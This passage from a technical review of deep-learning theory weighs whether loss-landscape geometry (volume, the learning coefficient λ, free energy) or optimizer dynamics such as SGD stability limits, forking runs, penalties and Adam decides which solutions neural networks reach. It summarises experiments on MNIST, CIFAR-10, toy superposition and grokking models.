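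| Dataset | Network | Weights | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 75,958 | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 76,282 | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST | Wider | 151,862 | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 75,958 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 76,282 | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 151,862 | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

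On MNIST, the typical random base network was 28.5% accurate with 30 training images and 75.0% with 600, while full-batch training reached 58.7% and 88.5%. In every case, the gap was smaller with 600 images than with 30. For the deeper network on MNIST, it widened between 300 and 600 images, but the trained accuracy there had an error range of four to six points. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

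With 600 images, the random base network still makes more errors than the trained one, and whether the gap is closing depends on how it is measured. The ratio of their errors rises from 1.7 with 30 images to 2.2 with 600 on MNIST, but falls from 1.7 to 1.4 on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in percentage points shrinks whenever both methods approach perfect accuracy, even if one keeps making twice as many errors as the other.

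The experiment also does not establish how rare the trained networks are. For the base model on MNIST with 600 images, their accuracy is 13.5 points above the peak, outside the ten-point window. Counting the networks at that accuracy would show how strongly training must favor them to overcome their small volume.

### Narrow teachers

Pakman and colleagues summarize the usual argument for why random networks that fit the data should generalize. If a random network computes the true function with probability *p*, guess and check needs at most about 1/*p* attempts on average to find a network that fits. This is like choosing among 1/*p* candidates, for which standard theory bounds the test error by roughly log(1/*p*)/*n* with *n* training examples.

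Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) showed that *p* can be surprisingly large if a narrow network, the teacher, generated the labels. Suppose the teacher has *w* units per layer, the network being drawn has *D* layers of *W* units, and each weight takes one of *q* values, including zero. The large network computes the teacher's function if *w* units in each layer copy the teacher's and give zero weight to all the others. This fixes about *wW* weights per layer and leaves the rest free, so the test error is at most about

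$$\frac{wWD\log q}{n}.$$

With *w* = 10, *W* = 1,000, *D* = 4 and *q* = 3, the copy fixes about 40,000 of the 4 million weights. The bound is informative above about 44,000 examples, compared with 4.4 million if all the weights counted.

With continuous weights, exact copies of the teacher have zero volume, but *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) shows that networks with weights close to a copy still compute nearly the same function. In general, the resulting bound is larger by a factor of the teacher's depth. The paper also allows some wrong labels, but if a fixed share ε is wrong, the bound is about *W*ε however much data there is. For *W* = 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

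These bounds get worse as networks get wider, whereas Peleg and Hein's random networks were about equally accurate at every width. The theory explains why random networks can eventually generalize, but it is too loose to predict the accuracies in the experiments.

### Volumes around trained networks

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume around networks trained in the ordinary way on up to 60,000 MNIST images. They moved the weights of each trained network in 500 random directions until the training loss exceeded 0.1, and estimated the volume from the distances moved.

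Networks trained on all 60,000 images also fit a training set of only 60 images, and they generalize far better than networks trained on the 60 alone (97.7% test accuracy against 67.5%). But in the loss landscape of the 60 images, they had much less volume around them, and training on the 60 images never found these better solutions. The volume hypothesis correctly predicts where training ends here, but the largest regions generalize poorly.

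As Fan and colleagues added data, nearly every solution lost volume. Solutions from small datasets soon exceeded the loss threshold on the new images and no longer counted as solutions, so solutions from larger datasets became the largest. For the MNIST network, the largest distance from a solution to the threshold scaled as the dataset size to the power −0.18. Ten times as much data therefore cuts the distance by about a third, which would divide the volume by about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ in a network with 100,000 weights.

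Solutions with small volume can still generalize badly, as Fan and colleagues found when they added images with wrong labels to the training set. The resulting solutions also had much less volume in the original landscape.

The volume estimate is crude because, in so many dimensions, the longest of the 500 distances dominates it. It also misses any low-loss region that a straight line from the solution does not reach. On two tasks, modular arithmetic and a spiral-shaped classification problem, training on larger datasets sometimes found solutions with less volume than others that also fit. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together have more volume than one large region. This reply is legitimate because the hypothesis concerns total volume, but it means that measurements around single solutions cannot refute the hypothesis.

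### From small networks to large ones

A binary network without any gradient training reaches 75% accuracy on ten classes of digits after 600 examples, so generalization does not require SGD. But the training method can matter a great deal even when the architecture and data stay the same. Changing only the scale of the starting weights raised SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3% on 16 images.

The size of the gap in a large network is much harder to infer. Large networks are trained on more data, which should help randomly drawn networks, but they also have more weights. Pakman and colleagues' wider network has twice as many weights as their base model. At 600 images, its gap is smaller than the base model's on MNIST but larger on Fashion-MNIST. Two widths are too few to tell whether the number of examples or the number of examples per weight determines the gap.

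Binary weights also remove much of the geometry that the rest of the debate is about. Because each weight can only be +1 or −1, the loss landscape has no curvature, no stability limit at 2/η and no learning coefficient λ. The counts test whether volume favors good solutions, but not whether λ ranks them correctly.

Language models never exactly fit the web text they are trained on, so testing them would require drawing networks at random from all those below a given training loss. Neither guess and check nor the Wang–Landau walk can do that for billions of weights.

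## Which experiments can tell landscape effects from trajectory effects?

Sampling networks at random is too slow for large networks, but other tests change one part of training, or compare where runs end with a ranking calculated from the landscape. These tests can help choose between the three positions from the opening section: the landscape determines where training ends, the landscape ranks the regions and the method determines which one training reaches, or the dynamics alone determine where training ends.

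### Handing a solution to another optimizer

One test trains a network to a low loss with one method, then continues from the same weights with another, keeping the loss function and data the same. If the landscape alone determines the solution, the weights should stay where they are. When they do move, the free energy should predict where they settle if the method only selects among regions ranked by free energy, but not if the dynamics alone determine the solution.

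Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, illustrate the test with a loss that has one parameter, two training examples and two solutions, *x* = 0 and *x* = 1. With η = 0.7, the distance from each solution changes per step as follows:

| Solution | Curvature, example 1 | Curvature, example 2 | Factor, gradient descent | Factor, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
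| *x* = 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| *x* = 1 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −0.4 | 0.86 or −1.66 |

Gradient descent can converge to either solution, *x* = 0 or *x* = 1. SGD started 0.00001 away from *x* = 1 but ended at *x* = 0. The two solutions have the same loss, sharpness, learning coefficient λ and volume of near-solutions, because all of these depend only on the average of the two examples' losses. Their free energies are therefore equal, even though SGD can stay only at *x* = 0.

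Wu and colleagues call the spread of curvature across examples non-uniformity. In the toy loss, it is the standard deviation of the two curvatures, which is 0 at *x* = 0 and 1.8 at *x* = 1. SGD with a small batch size *B* can stay at a solution only if the solution's non-uniformity is at most about √*B*/η and its sharpness is at most 2/η.

They then trained a network on 1,000 FashionMNIST images by full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1, and did the same after adding 200 images with random labels. The two solutions had a sharpness of 19.7 and 19.9, just below the limit of 20, and a non-uniformity of 45.2 and 51.7. Wu and colleagues continued training from these solutions with other settings:

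| Continued with | Largest value allowed | Value at the solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1, batch of 1 | non-uniformity 10 | 45.2 and 51.7 | leaves |
| SGD, η = 0.1, batch of 4 | non-uniformity 20 | 45.2 and 51.7 | leaves |
| SGD, η = 0.1, batch of 100 | non-uniformity 100 | 51.7 | stays |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | sharpness 6.7 | 19.7 and 19.9 | leaves |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.5 | sharpness 4 | 19.7 and 19.9 | leaves |

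The stability limits predicted every result, which is strong evidence against the view that the landscape alone decides which solution training reaches. There is little evidence on the other two views, because Wu and colleagues measured the sharpness and non-uniformity of the new solutions but not their volume or λ. On the clean images, test accuracy rose from 80.04% to at most 80.73%, which is too little to show that the new solutions were better.

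Later theory shows that SGD has a stricter stability limit than gradient descent. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that any solution stable for SGD has a Hessian trace (the sum of the curvatures) of at most 2/η. A solution with a curvature of 4 in each of 100 directions has a sharpness far below gradient descent's limit of 200 at η = 0.01, but its trace is 400, so SGD cannot stay there. The difference from gradient descent shrinks quickly as batches grow. According to *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023), SGD has the same threshold as a method that takes a single-example step with a probability of about one over the batch size and a full-batch step otherwise.

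These criteria use the mean squared distance from the solution, which a few large excursions can dominate. Suppose SGD picks at random between two batches with curvatures of 80 and 300. At η = 0.01, a step on the first batch shrinks the distance to a fifth, and a step on the second doubles it. The mean square roughly doubles at every step, but a typical run converges, because one step on each batch multiplies the distance by 0.4. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses the long-run growth rate of the distance, and shows that training can end at a solution exactly when the solution is stable by this measure. The result does not determine how often SGD reaches each solution.

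Two experiments from earlier sections are also hand-overs. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the learning rate mid-run, and the sharpness rose to the new limit. Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly drawn networks, and it improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

### Forking a run

To find out when a training run commits to a region of the loss landscape, one can copy the weights at step *k* and train the copies to the end with the same optimizer and settings, but each with the data in a different order. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) did this for five image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They called a network stable if the error barrier on the straight line between the finished copies was below two percentage points.

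| Network | Dataset | Copies stay connected if they split after |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 (1.5% of training) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 (3%) |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 (16%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 (20%) |

When the four larger networks split at the start, the error along the straight line between the copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. Copies that split later also had fewer steps to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with the full number of steps after the split and a restarted learning-rate schedule, and got indistinguishable results.

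Runs thus settle into a region long before they have fitted the data. If a sampler had time to explore the whole posterior, its final position would not depend on its starting point, and copies that split at 3% of training would have no more in common than copies that split at the start. So training with SGD does not sample from the entire low-loss set.

However, the test does not show that the choice a run commits to matters. In the two-parameter network *abx*, a run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) always reaches the branch where both weights are positive. A run that starts at (0.01, −0.01) first moves towards the origin, and noise then determines whether both weights become positive or both negative. Data order affects the outcome only in the second case, but the two branches compute the same functions and have equal free energy. Copies of a real network can likewise end up apart because their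 hidden units are in a different order.

If the landscape determines which regions training favors, copies that split early may land in different regions, but these should have similar free energy. If the dynamics alone determine the region, the free energies can differ widely. Frankle and colleagues did not measure free energy, and the table uses test error, whereas free energy depends on training loss. When stability is measured by training error instead, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the splitting times they tried.

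In one setting, the separation coincided with lower accuracy. Frankle and colleagues removed most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. At the standard learning rate, copies of the pruned VGG-16 ended in disconnected regions, and the pruned network reached 90.9% accuracy, against 93.7% for the full network. At a tenth of that rate, the copies stayed connected and the pruned network nearly matched the full one (91.6% and 91.7%).

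### Replacing the dynamics with a penalty

When an optimizer tends to reach certain solutions because of how it moves, one test is to remove the cause of that tendency, add a loss term meant to reproduce it, and check whether training gives the same result. If it does, the tendency is equivalent to a change in the landscape.

For gradient descent with small steps, the term is known. Let *g* be the gradient and *H* the Hessian. A step moves the weights by −η*g*, while gradient flow over the same time η moves them by −η*g* + ½η²*Hg*, up to smaller terms. Adding (η/4)‖*g*‖² to the loss adds ½η*Hg* to its gradient, which cancels the difference. Gradient descent therefore approximately follows gradient flow on

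$$L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\lVert\nabla L(w)\rVert^2.$$

For SGD, the penalty uses the average squared norm of the minibatch gradients instead of ‖∇*L*‖². This average exceeds ‖∇*L*‖² by the variance of the minibatch gradients, so the penalty is larger where those gradients differ more from each other.

In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues used this kind of penalty to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every step. The network reached 95.68% validation accuracy, comparable to a strong SGD baseline. Accuracy was still above 95% without random changes to the images, which are another source of noise. Ordinary full-batch training had produced sharp networks that neither trained nor generalized well.

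The experiment shows that minibatch noise is not necessary for good generalization in such networks. It is weaker evidence that the penalty has the same effect as the noise, because Geiping and colleagues also trained for more steps and clipped the gradient norm. They compared accuracy rather than individual predictions, so the two methods may have learned different functions.

The approximation behind the penalty also fails at the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss with curvature *a*, when η*a* is 0.5, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.5, and gradient flow on the penalized loss multiplies it by 0.54 over the same time. When η*a* is 1.9, the factor for gradient descent is −0.9, so the weights swing across the minimum at every step. The flow has a factor of 0.02 and never crosses the minimum. An experiment with this penalty therefore cannot test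 the effect of those swings. An experiment with the averaged equation of Cohen, Damian and colleagues can, because that equation includes the push towards lower curvature that the swings cause.

A successful replacement would leave the learning coefficient λ unchanged for a network that fits every example exactly under a squared-error loss. Near such a solution, the squared gradient of each batch's loss is at most a constant times that loss, so the penalty multiplies the excess loss by a bounded factor. This changes the constant in the volume V(ε) but not the exponent λ. With η = 0.01, the penalty raises the curvature of a bowl from 100 to 150, which narrows the band of near-solutions by about a fifth, but raises a curvature of 1 only to 1.005. A supporter of the geometry-first account could accept the penalized loss as the real landscape, but that landscape would depend on the learning rate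 and the batch size.

### Ranking solutions before training

The most direct test calculates the free energies first and then checks where training goes. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, did this for a small network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The weights assign each input a vector in the plane. At some points where the gradient is zero, several of these vectors form a regular polygon and the rest are zero:

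| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the unused input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

The hexagon fits better than the pentagon but has a higher λ, because it fixes three more parameters (the sixth vector's two coordinates and its bias) and each adds a half to λ. Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would shift from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 data points. In their samples from the posterior, the shift came between 600 and 700. This confirms the free-energy formula in a case where λ is known exactly. The terms *nL* + λ log *n* alone would put the shift near 445, so the formula's smaller terms still matter at these sample sizes.

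Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 data points. One set of runs started near a four-sided arrangement, and another started from 400 samples of the posterior for 100 data points. The loss levelled off at the predicted arrangements, and the runs moved from high loss and low estimated λ to lower loss and higher λ. One sequence went from a square to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with a positive bias. They did not observe the step from pentagon to hexagon, although the posterior already favored the hexagon at 1,000 data points.

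The levelling off is weak evidence for the influence of volume, because the gradient is zero at these points and any gradient method slows down near them. The missing transition to the hexagon is more informative. The pentagon with a positive bias has the same λ as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the two leading terms of the free energy favor the hexagon by 13.6 at 1,000 data points, a factor of about 800,000 in posterior weight. Some runs still moved to the pentagon. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition to the hexagon may just be very improbable in any one SGD step.

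Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis allows for this. Under it, whenever training jumps between two regions, the posterior makes the same jump at some dataset size, but training need not make every jump the posterior makes. If training regularly jumped to regions with lower loss and lower λ, that would be evidence against the hypothesis, because neither the loss nor λ would then favor the old region at small *n*. All the jumps they saw raised the estimated λ.

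#### Grokking

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) report such a fall in λ in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, but in a setting where the training loss is already close to zero. They trained a network with one hidden layer of squaring units to add numbers modulo a prime *p*. The network first memorized the training examples and generalized much later. Over 100 random starts with *p* = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the estimated λ rose and then fell as validation accuracy jumped. Among solutions with equal loss, the free energy favors those with lower λ, so the runs moved in the favored direction.

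The paper's theory does not establish that ranking in advance. Its formulas put λ for the memorizing solution between ½*p*(2*p* − 1) and ½*pK*, where *K* is the number of hidden units, and λ for a generic solution after feature learning at ½*K*(3*p* − 1). For the network above, these are at most 27,136 for memorizing and 80,896 for generalizing, the reverse of that ranking. The formulas are not comparable, because the memorizing one treats the hidden layer as frozen and so leaves out most of the parameters. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may behave as if it had fewer distinct units, which would lower the second figure. It would fall below the first only with 343 or fewer distinct units, out of 1,024.

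The support for the ranking comes from the measured curves, which show λ and generalization changing together. This would also happen if weight decay or slow feature learning caused both changes. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing of the transition to the optimizer and say that the theoretical link between the posterior and SGD remains open.

#### Success rates with a known best solution

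*Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting where solutions can be ranked without estimating λ. A teacher network labels the data, and a student network with at least as many hidden units learns to reproduce the labels. A student that matches the teacher has zero loss and any other minimum has a positive loss, so with enough data the matching solution ranks first.

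Many students did not reach it. Sandbrink and colleagues sorted the failures into two groups. In one, some hidden units had moved so far that they were on for all the training inputs or for none. In the other, every unit was still on for some inputs and off for others, but the units were arranged wrongly. Students succeeded most often when the teacher's units pointed in very different directions and had mixed output signs, and least often when they pointed in similar directions and had the same sign.

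Training usually began with random student weights. How closely these matched the teacher's weights predicted success better than chance, but it did not predict the second group of failures. Switching from gradient flow to Adam did not raise the success rate. Training the output weights ten times faster and the hidden units' biases ten times slower did raise it, mostly because fewer units left the range of the data. Doing the opposite lowered the success rate.

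Changing the relative learning rates doesn't move any minimum or alter its volume, but it does change how many starting points lead to each one. The volume of near-solutions around a minimum therefore differs from the volume of starting points that lead to it, and training success depends on the latter. This is evidence against the view that the landscape alone decides which solution training reaches. The ranking of minima by volume may still affect the dynamics, since the matching solution was still the most common result for some teachers.

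### What can spoil these tests

Unequal training loss is the easiest problem to overlook, because a small gap can outweigh a large difference in λ, as it did for the stock-forecasting networks.

Unfinished training can look like a permanent difference. A run still in the pentagon after 5,000 epochs may have left it by 50,000, and a student stuck in a poor minimum would eventually get out if its training included enough noise. Longer training can cause the opposite error by erasing a difference between copies. Frankle and colleagues' control for the number of steps is a good example of how to deal with this.

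A 2020 study by You and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent could not match SGD, however long one tuned it. Geiping and colleagues, who cite that study, got a different result because they changed settings that researchers had spent years optimizing for small batches. A failure to reproduce an effect is therefore weak evidence unless both methods had comparable tuning.

Results can also depend on the starting weights. Chen and colleagues started some runs near a square arrangement so that the runs would pass through several high-loss arrangements. This makes the sequence easy to see but doesn't show how often it occurs from ordinary starts. In Sandbrink and colleagues' simplest system, with one hidden unit, no student that began with the wrong output sign matched the teacher. Experimenters should therefore report results over many random starts and specify how they sampled them.

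Errors in the estimated λ affect any test that relies on it. The theory defines λ at a local minimum, but Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator throughout training and get stable values only with a strong enough pull back towards the starting weights. Chen and colleagues got negative estimates at some very flat points, although the estimates were still in the right order.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, explain that existing convergence proofs for the samplers behind these estimates assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance in parameter space. This assumption fails even for a two-layer linear network, whose loss is a polynomial of degree four. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where the true λ is known, and found that the one with RMSProp's rescaling recovered it best. The test does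 not show how accurate the estimates are for nonlinear networks.

The sampler's step size can bias a comparison between optimizers in particular, because the sampler has a stability limit of its own. Suppose it takes noisy gradient steps of size $\epsilon$ on $n\beta L$, where β is 1/log *n*, and let *h* be $\tfrac12\epsilon n\beta a$ for a direction of curvature *a*. On a quadratic, without the pull towards the start and without minibatch noise, that direction adds

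$$\frac{1}{2-h}$$

to the estimated λ instead of the correct ½. With *n* = 50,000 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, a direction with curvature 4 adds 0.52 and one with curvature 40 adds 0.93. Above a curvature of about 87, the sampler diverges. If one optimizer ends in a sharper place than another, its solution can therefore get a higher estimate even when the true λ is the same.

### The tests side by side

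| Test | Held fixed | Changed | Expected if the landscape ranks and the method selects | Expected if the dynamics alone decide | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-over | Loss, data, weights at the switch | Optimizer, learning rate or batch size | Leaves if unstable, then settles in the best-ranked region it can reach | Leaves if unstable, and the new region has no relation to the ranking | Stability limits predicted every departure; ranking of the new regions unknown |
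| Fork | Weights at step *k*, optimizer, settings | Data order | Copies end in regions of similar free energy | Early copies can end in regions of very different free energy | Copies of larger networks separate unless they split after 1.5% to 20% of training; free energies unknown |
| Penalty | Architecture, data | Noise removed, penalty added | Result returns if the penalty favors the same regions | Result depends on the path, so a penalty need not restore it | Accuracy returned with a penalty, longer training and gradient clipping |
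| Ranking first, polygons | Loss, data | Starting weights | Runs end in the best-ranked region they can reach | Endpoints have no relation to the ranking | Runs followed rising λ and falling loss, but did not step from pentagon to hexagon |
| Ranking first, grokking | Task and type of network | Random starts, size, settings | At equal loss, runs move to lower λ | λ has no regular direction | Estimated λ fell as the network generalized |
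| Ranking first, teacher and student | Teacher, data | Starting weights, optimizer, relative learning rates | Runs reach the matching solution unless something blocks them | Success depends only on the start and the method | Many failures, and relative learning rates changed how often they occurred |

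## Do these results refute the geometry-first account or select among regions it ranks?

The hand-over experiments rule out the view that the landscape alone determines where training ends, but they do not show whether the training method selects among regions that the free energy ranks. The two-parameter network *abx*, with loss ½(*ab* − 1)², is small enough to work out exactly what such selection would mean.

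### When the learning coefficient is tied

Every point on the curve *ab* = 1 computes the same function and has a learning coefficient λ of ½, so λ ranks them equally. The sharpness is *a*² + *b*², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 9.1 at (3, ⅓). At η = 0.5 the limit 2/η is 4, so gradient descent can stay at (1, 1) but not at (3, ⅓). In the notation of the opening section, the factor *s* is 1 at points on the curve where the sharpness is at most 4, and 0 at the others.

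The next term in the volume does favor the flatter point. The band of near-solutions is 2.1 times as wide around (1, 1) as around (3, ⅓), which lowers the free energy there by 0.76. This difference does not depend on the amount of data.

Suppose both parameters have a standard normal prior. With plenty of data, 87% of the posterior weight on the curve lies where the sharpness is at most 4, so a learning rate of 0.5 rules out the other 13%. Gradient flow preserves *a*² − *b*², so we can also calculate where it ends from random starts. If the starting points come from the same normal distribution, 8.5% of runs end where the sharpness is above 4. In this example, gradient flow and the posterior therefore give similar distributions even without a stability limit, and the limit removes only the high-sharpness tail.

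The learning rate excluded points that volume already made slightly less likely, and all of them compute the same function. This is not evidence against the geometry-first account, but it doesn't support the account either, because instability moves the weights here. At a small enough learning rate, a run that converges to (3, ⅓) stays there.

The limit also does not determine what happens to a run that starts near an excluded minimum. At η = 0.5, a run that starts near (2.2, 0.45), where the sharpness is 5.05, oscillates for about 15 steps and settles at a sharpness of 2.9. A run that starts near (3, ⅓) diverges because the sharpness there is above 4/η, the upper boundary of the catapult range.

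Many optimizer effects in earlier sections involve the same kind of tie. λ is equal at all the solutions of the diagonal linear networks, on the smooth surfaces of minimizers that Gan and Li and colleagues study, and for the two functions that separate AdamW from Muon. To leading order, the free energy does not rank the solutions in these cases, so the results cannot contradict it. But they show that the optimizer can decide which function a network learns when λ is tied. Testing the ranking requires regions with different λ.

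### Arrival time

The simplest losses with different λ are *x*ᵏ/*k*, where *k* is even. The loss is below ε when |*x*| is less than (*k*ε)^(1/*k*), so the volume shrinks as ε^(1/*k*) and λ is 1/*k*. A minimum with a higher *k* is more degenerate, and at small ε it has more room around it. Gradient flow also slows down near it, because the slope *x*^(*k*−1) vanishes faster. For *k* above 2, solving the equation gives

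$$x(t) = \left(x_0^{-(k-2)} + (k-2)\,t\right)^{-1/(k-2)},$$

which falls as *t*^(−1/(*k*−2)) in the long run. For *k* = 2, the distance shrinks exponentially instead. Starting from *x* = 1, the times are:

| *k* | λ | Distance at which the loss is 10⁻⁶ | Time to reach that loss | Time to reach *x* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.0014 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.045 | 250 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 0.13 | 760 | 25 million |
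| 8 | 1/8 | 0.23 | 1,100 | 170 billion |

The last column overstates the problem for the geometry-first account. The posterior gives nearly full weight to any point whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the minimum, so a run only has to reach that loss. For a million data points, this takes 1,100 units of time at *k* = 8, which is still 170 times as long as at *k* = 2.

The loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ from earlier sections can show whether slow arrival changes which solution a run reaches, because it has more than one minimum. It is zero on both coordinate axes. Away from the origin, λ is ¼ on the axis where *w*₂ = 0 and ½ on the axis where *w*₁ = 0. Gradient flow preserves 2*w*₁² − *w*₂², so a run ends on the low-λ axis if this quantity is positive at the start and on the high-λ axis if it is negative. From a standard normal start, 61% of runs end on the low-λ axis.

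The posterior distribution is very different. Consider the part of the high-λ axis that is more than 0.5 from the origin, and take the standard normal distribution as the prior:

| | Share in this part |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, any number of data points | 30% |
| Posterior, 100 data points | 17% |
| Posterior, 1 million data points | 1.4% |

The stability limit does not explain the gap. The sharpness at a distance *w*₂ along the high-λ axis is 2*w*₂⁴, so at η = 0.01 the limit excludes only points more than 3.2 from the origin. Here the landscape ranks two regions, a run can stay in either one, and the starting point alone determines which one it reaches.

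Noise can restore the ranking if the run is long enough. In the valley model of Di Carlo and colleagues, noise of strength *T* pushes a run on the high-λ axis towards the origin, where it can cross to the other axis. Starting from *w*₂ = 1, the crossing takes roughly 1/(2*T*) units of time on average. To reproduce the posterior for *n* data points, *T* has to be 1/*n*, so with a million data points the crossing takes about 500,000 units, or 50 million steps at η = 0.01. Stronger noise makes the crossing faster but corresponds to a posterior for fewer data points.

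Adam shortens the approach to degenerate minima dramatically. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, prove that on *x*ᵏ/*k*, for *k* of 4 or more, Adam's distance from the minimum eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step,

$$\beta_2^{\,1/(2(k-2))},$$

where β₂ is the decay rate of Adam's average of squared gradients. Momentum without Adam's rescaling gives no such gain, since its distance falls at the same power-law rate as that of gradient flow.

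This happens because Adam's average of squared gradients lags behind the gradients. Each step multiplies the average by at least β₂, while the squared gradient shrinks faster. Adam divides by the square root of the average, so the effective step size grows by a factor of β₂^(−1/2) per step. This growth offsets the vanishing curvature, which is proportional to *x*^(*k*−2). The product of step size and curvature stays constant when *x* shrinks at the rate above.

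At this rate, with the common setting β₂ = 0.999 and *k* = 4, Adam takes about 18,000 steps to reduce the distance a hundredfold. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 takes 5 million steps to reduce it from 1 to 0.01. The theorem is local, and it requires β₁, the decay rate of Adam's momentum, to be small enough relative to β₂. For *k* = 4, β₁ must be below β₂. The theorem also leaves out δ, the constant in Adam's denominator. With δ = 10⁻⁸, a learning rate of 0.001 and *k* = 8, the denominator falls to the size of δ at a distance of about 0.03, and the acceleration stops there.

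Adam can approach degenerate minima faster without ending at them more often. On *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, moves both parameters towards zero at the same speed, so the one that starts closer to zero gets there first. From a standard normal start, 50% of runs end on the low-λ axis, compared with 61% under gradient flow. Changing the optimizer moves the outcome away from the ranking by λ, even though Bai and colleagues' result suggests that Adam should approach the low-λ axis much faster.

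### A posterior adjusted for access

Can a theory of SGD include both the volume of a region and how easily training moves through it? The most direct attempt is by Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, who describe late training as diffusion through a porous material, like water seeping through soil. The low-loss settings are the pores. The derivation has four steps:

1. The local learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of the pores scales, so it serves as the dimension of the material.
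2. A second number, the spectral dimension *d*ₛ, describes how fast SGD spreads through the pores. The volume it has visited by time *t* grows as *t*^(*d*ₛ/2).
3. Together these determine how far the weights move. The distance from the start grows as *t*^(*d*ₛ/2λ), while ordinary random motion gives *t*^(1/2).
4. At a chosen length scale ξ, the strength of the diffusion is then

$$D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}.$$

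If λ is nearly constant in a region and the process settles there, the long-run distribution of the weights is proportional to *e*^(−γ*L*/*D*), where γ is the learning rate. The Bayesian posterior for *m* data points is proportional to the prior times *e*^(−*mL*). The two exponential factors favor the same settings but differ in temperature, meaning how strongly they penalize extra loss. With γ = 1, raising SGD's distribution to the power *mD* and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe SGD's distribution as a posterior tempered by accessibility.

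To test this, they trained 500 small ReLU networks by SGD on a synthetic task with two interlocking crescents of points. They then sampled the posterior with noisy gradient steps and grouped the solutions into clusters. Before the correction, one cluster held a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior samples. After the correction, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero for identical distributions).

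The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears from this number. They chose ξ by comparing the predicted distribution with the observed one at different scales, so the test had a free parameter. They also started the posterior samples from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ. The samples therefore cannot reveal regions with high posterior weight that SGD never reaches, and those are the regions that matter for selection.

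Hennick and De Baerdemacker's description of diffusion also doesn't match the scale they tested. They say that diffusion is stronger where λ is small, which follows from the formula when ξ is above 1. But their test used ξ = 0.5, which makes *D* equal to 1 when λ equals *d*ₛ and 4 when λ is twice *d*ₛ, so diffusion is stronger where λ is large.

They also tested the predicted movement in image classifiers and in language models with 1 to 33 million parameters, and power laws fitted the measured movement well. The measurements agreed with the theory's prediction that *d*ₛ is at most λ, but this only confirms that the weights moved no faster than ordinary random motion would, because they calculated *d*ₛ by multiplying the measured growth rate of the distance by 2λ.

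The theory is limited in what it can explain about selection because it assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a steady state and a nearly constant λ. The free energy is useful for comparing regions with different λ, but the theorem does not cover those comparisons. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also acknowledge that the theory does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

The paper does not discuss the edge of stability and cites none of the main papers on it. The loss is zero everywhere on the curve *ab* = 1, so the tempered distribution gives (1, 1) and (3, ⅓) the same density. Of these two points, gradient descent at η = 0.5 can stay only at (1, 1). Changing the temperature does not fix this, because it never reduces the density at a zero-loss point to zero. The noise in the model also disappears as the batch grows to the whole dataset, but the oscillations at the edge of stability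 remain, and they still push towards lower sharpness.

### Estimated learning coefficients and training settings

Experiments can also check directly whether training settings change λ. In the ResNet18 experiments from the opening section, Lau and colleagues changed one setting at a time and found that larger learning rates, smaller batches and stronger momentum each lowered the estimated LLC. The learning-rate and batch-size effects also held when they trained with momentum. An explicit penalty on the squared weights lowered the estimated LLC as well.

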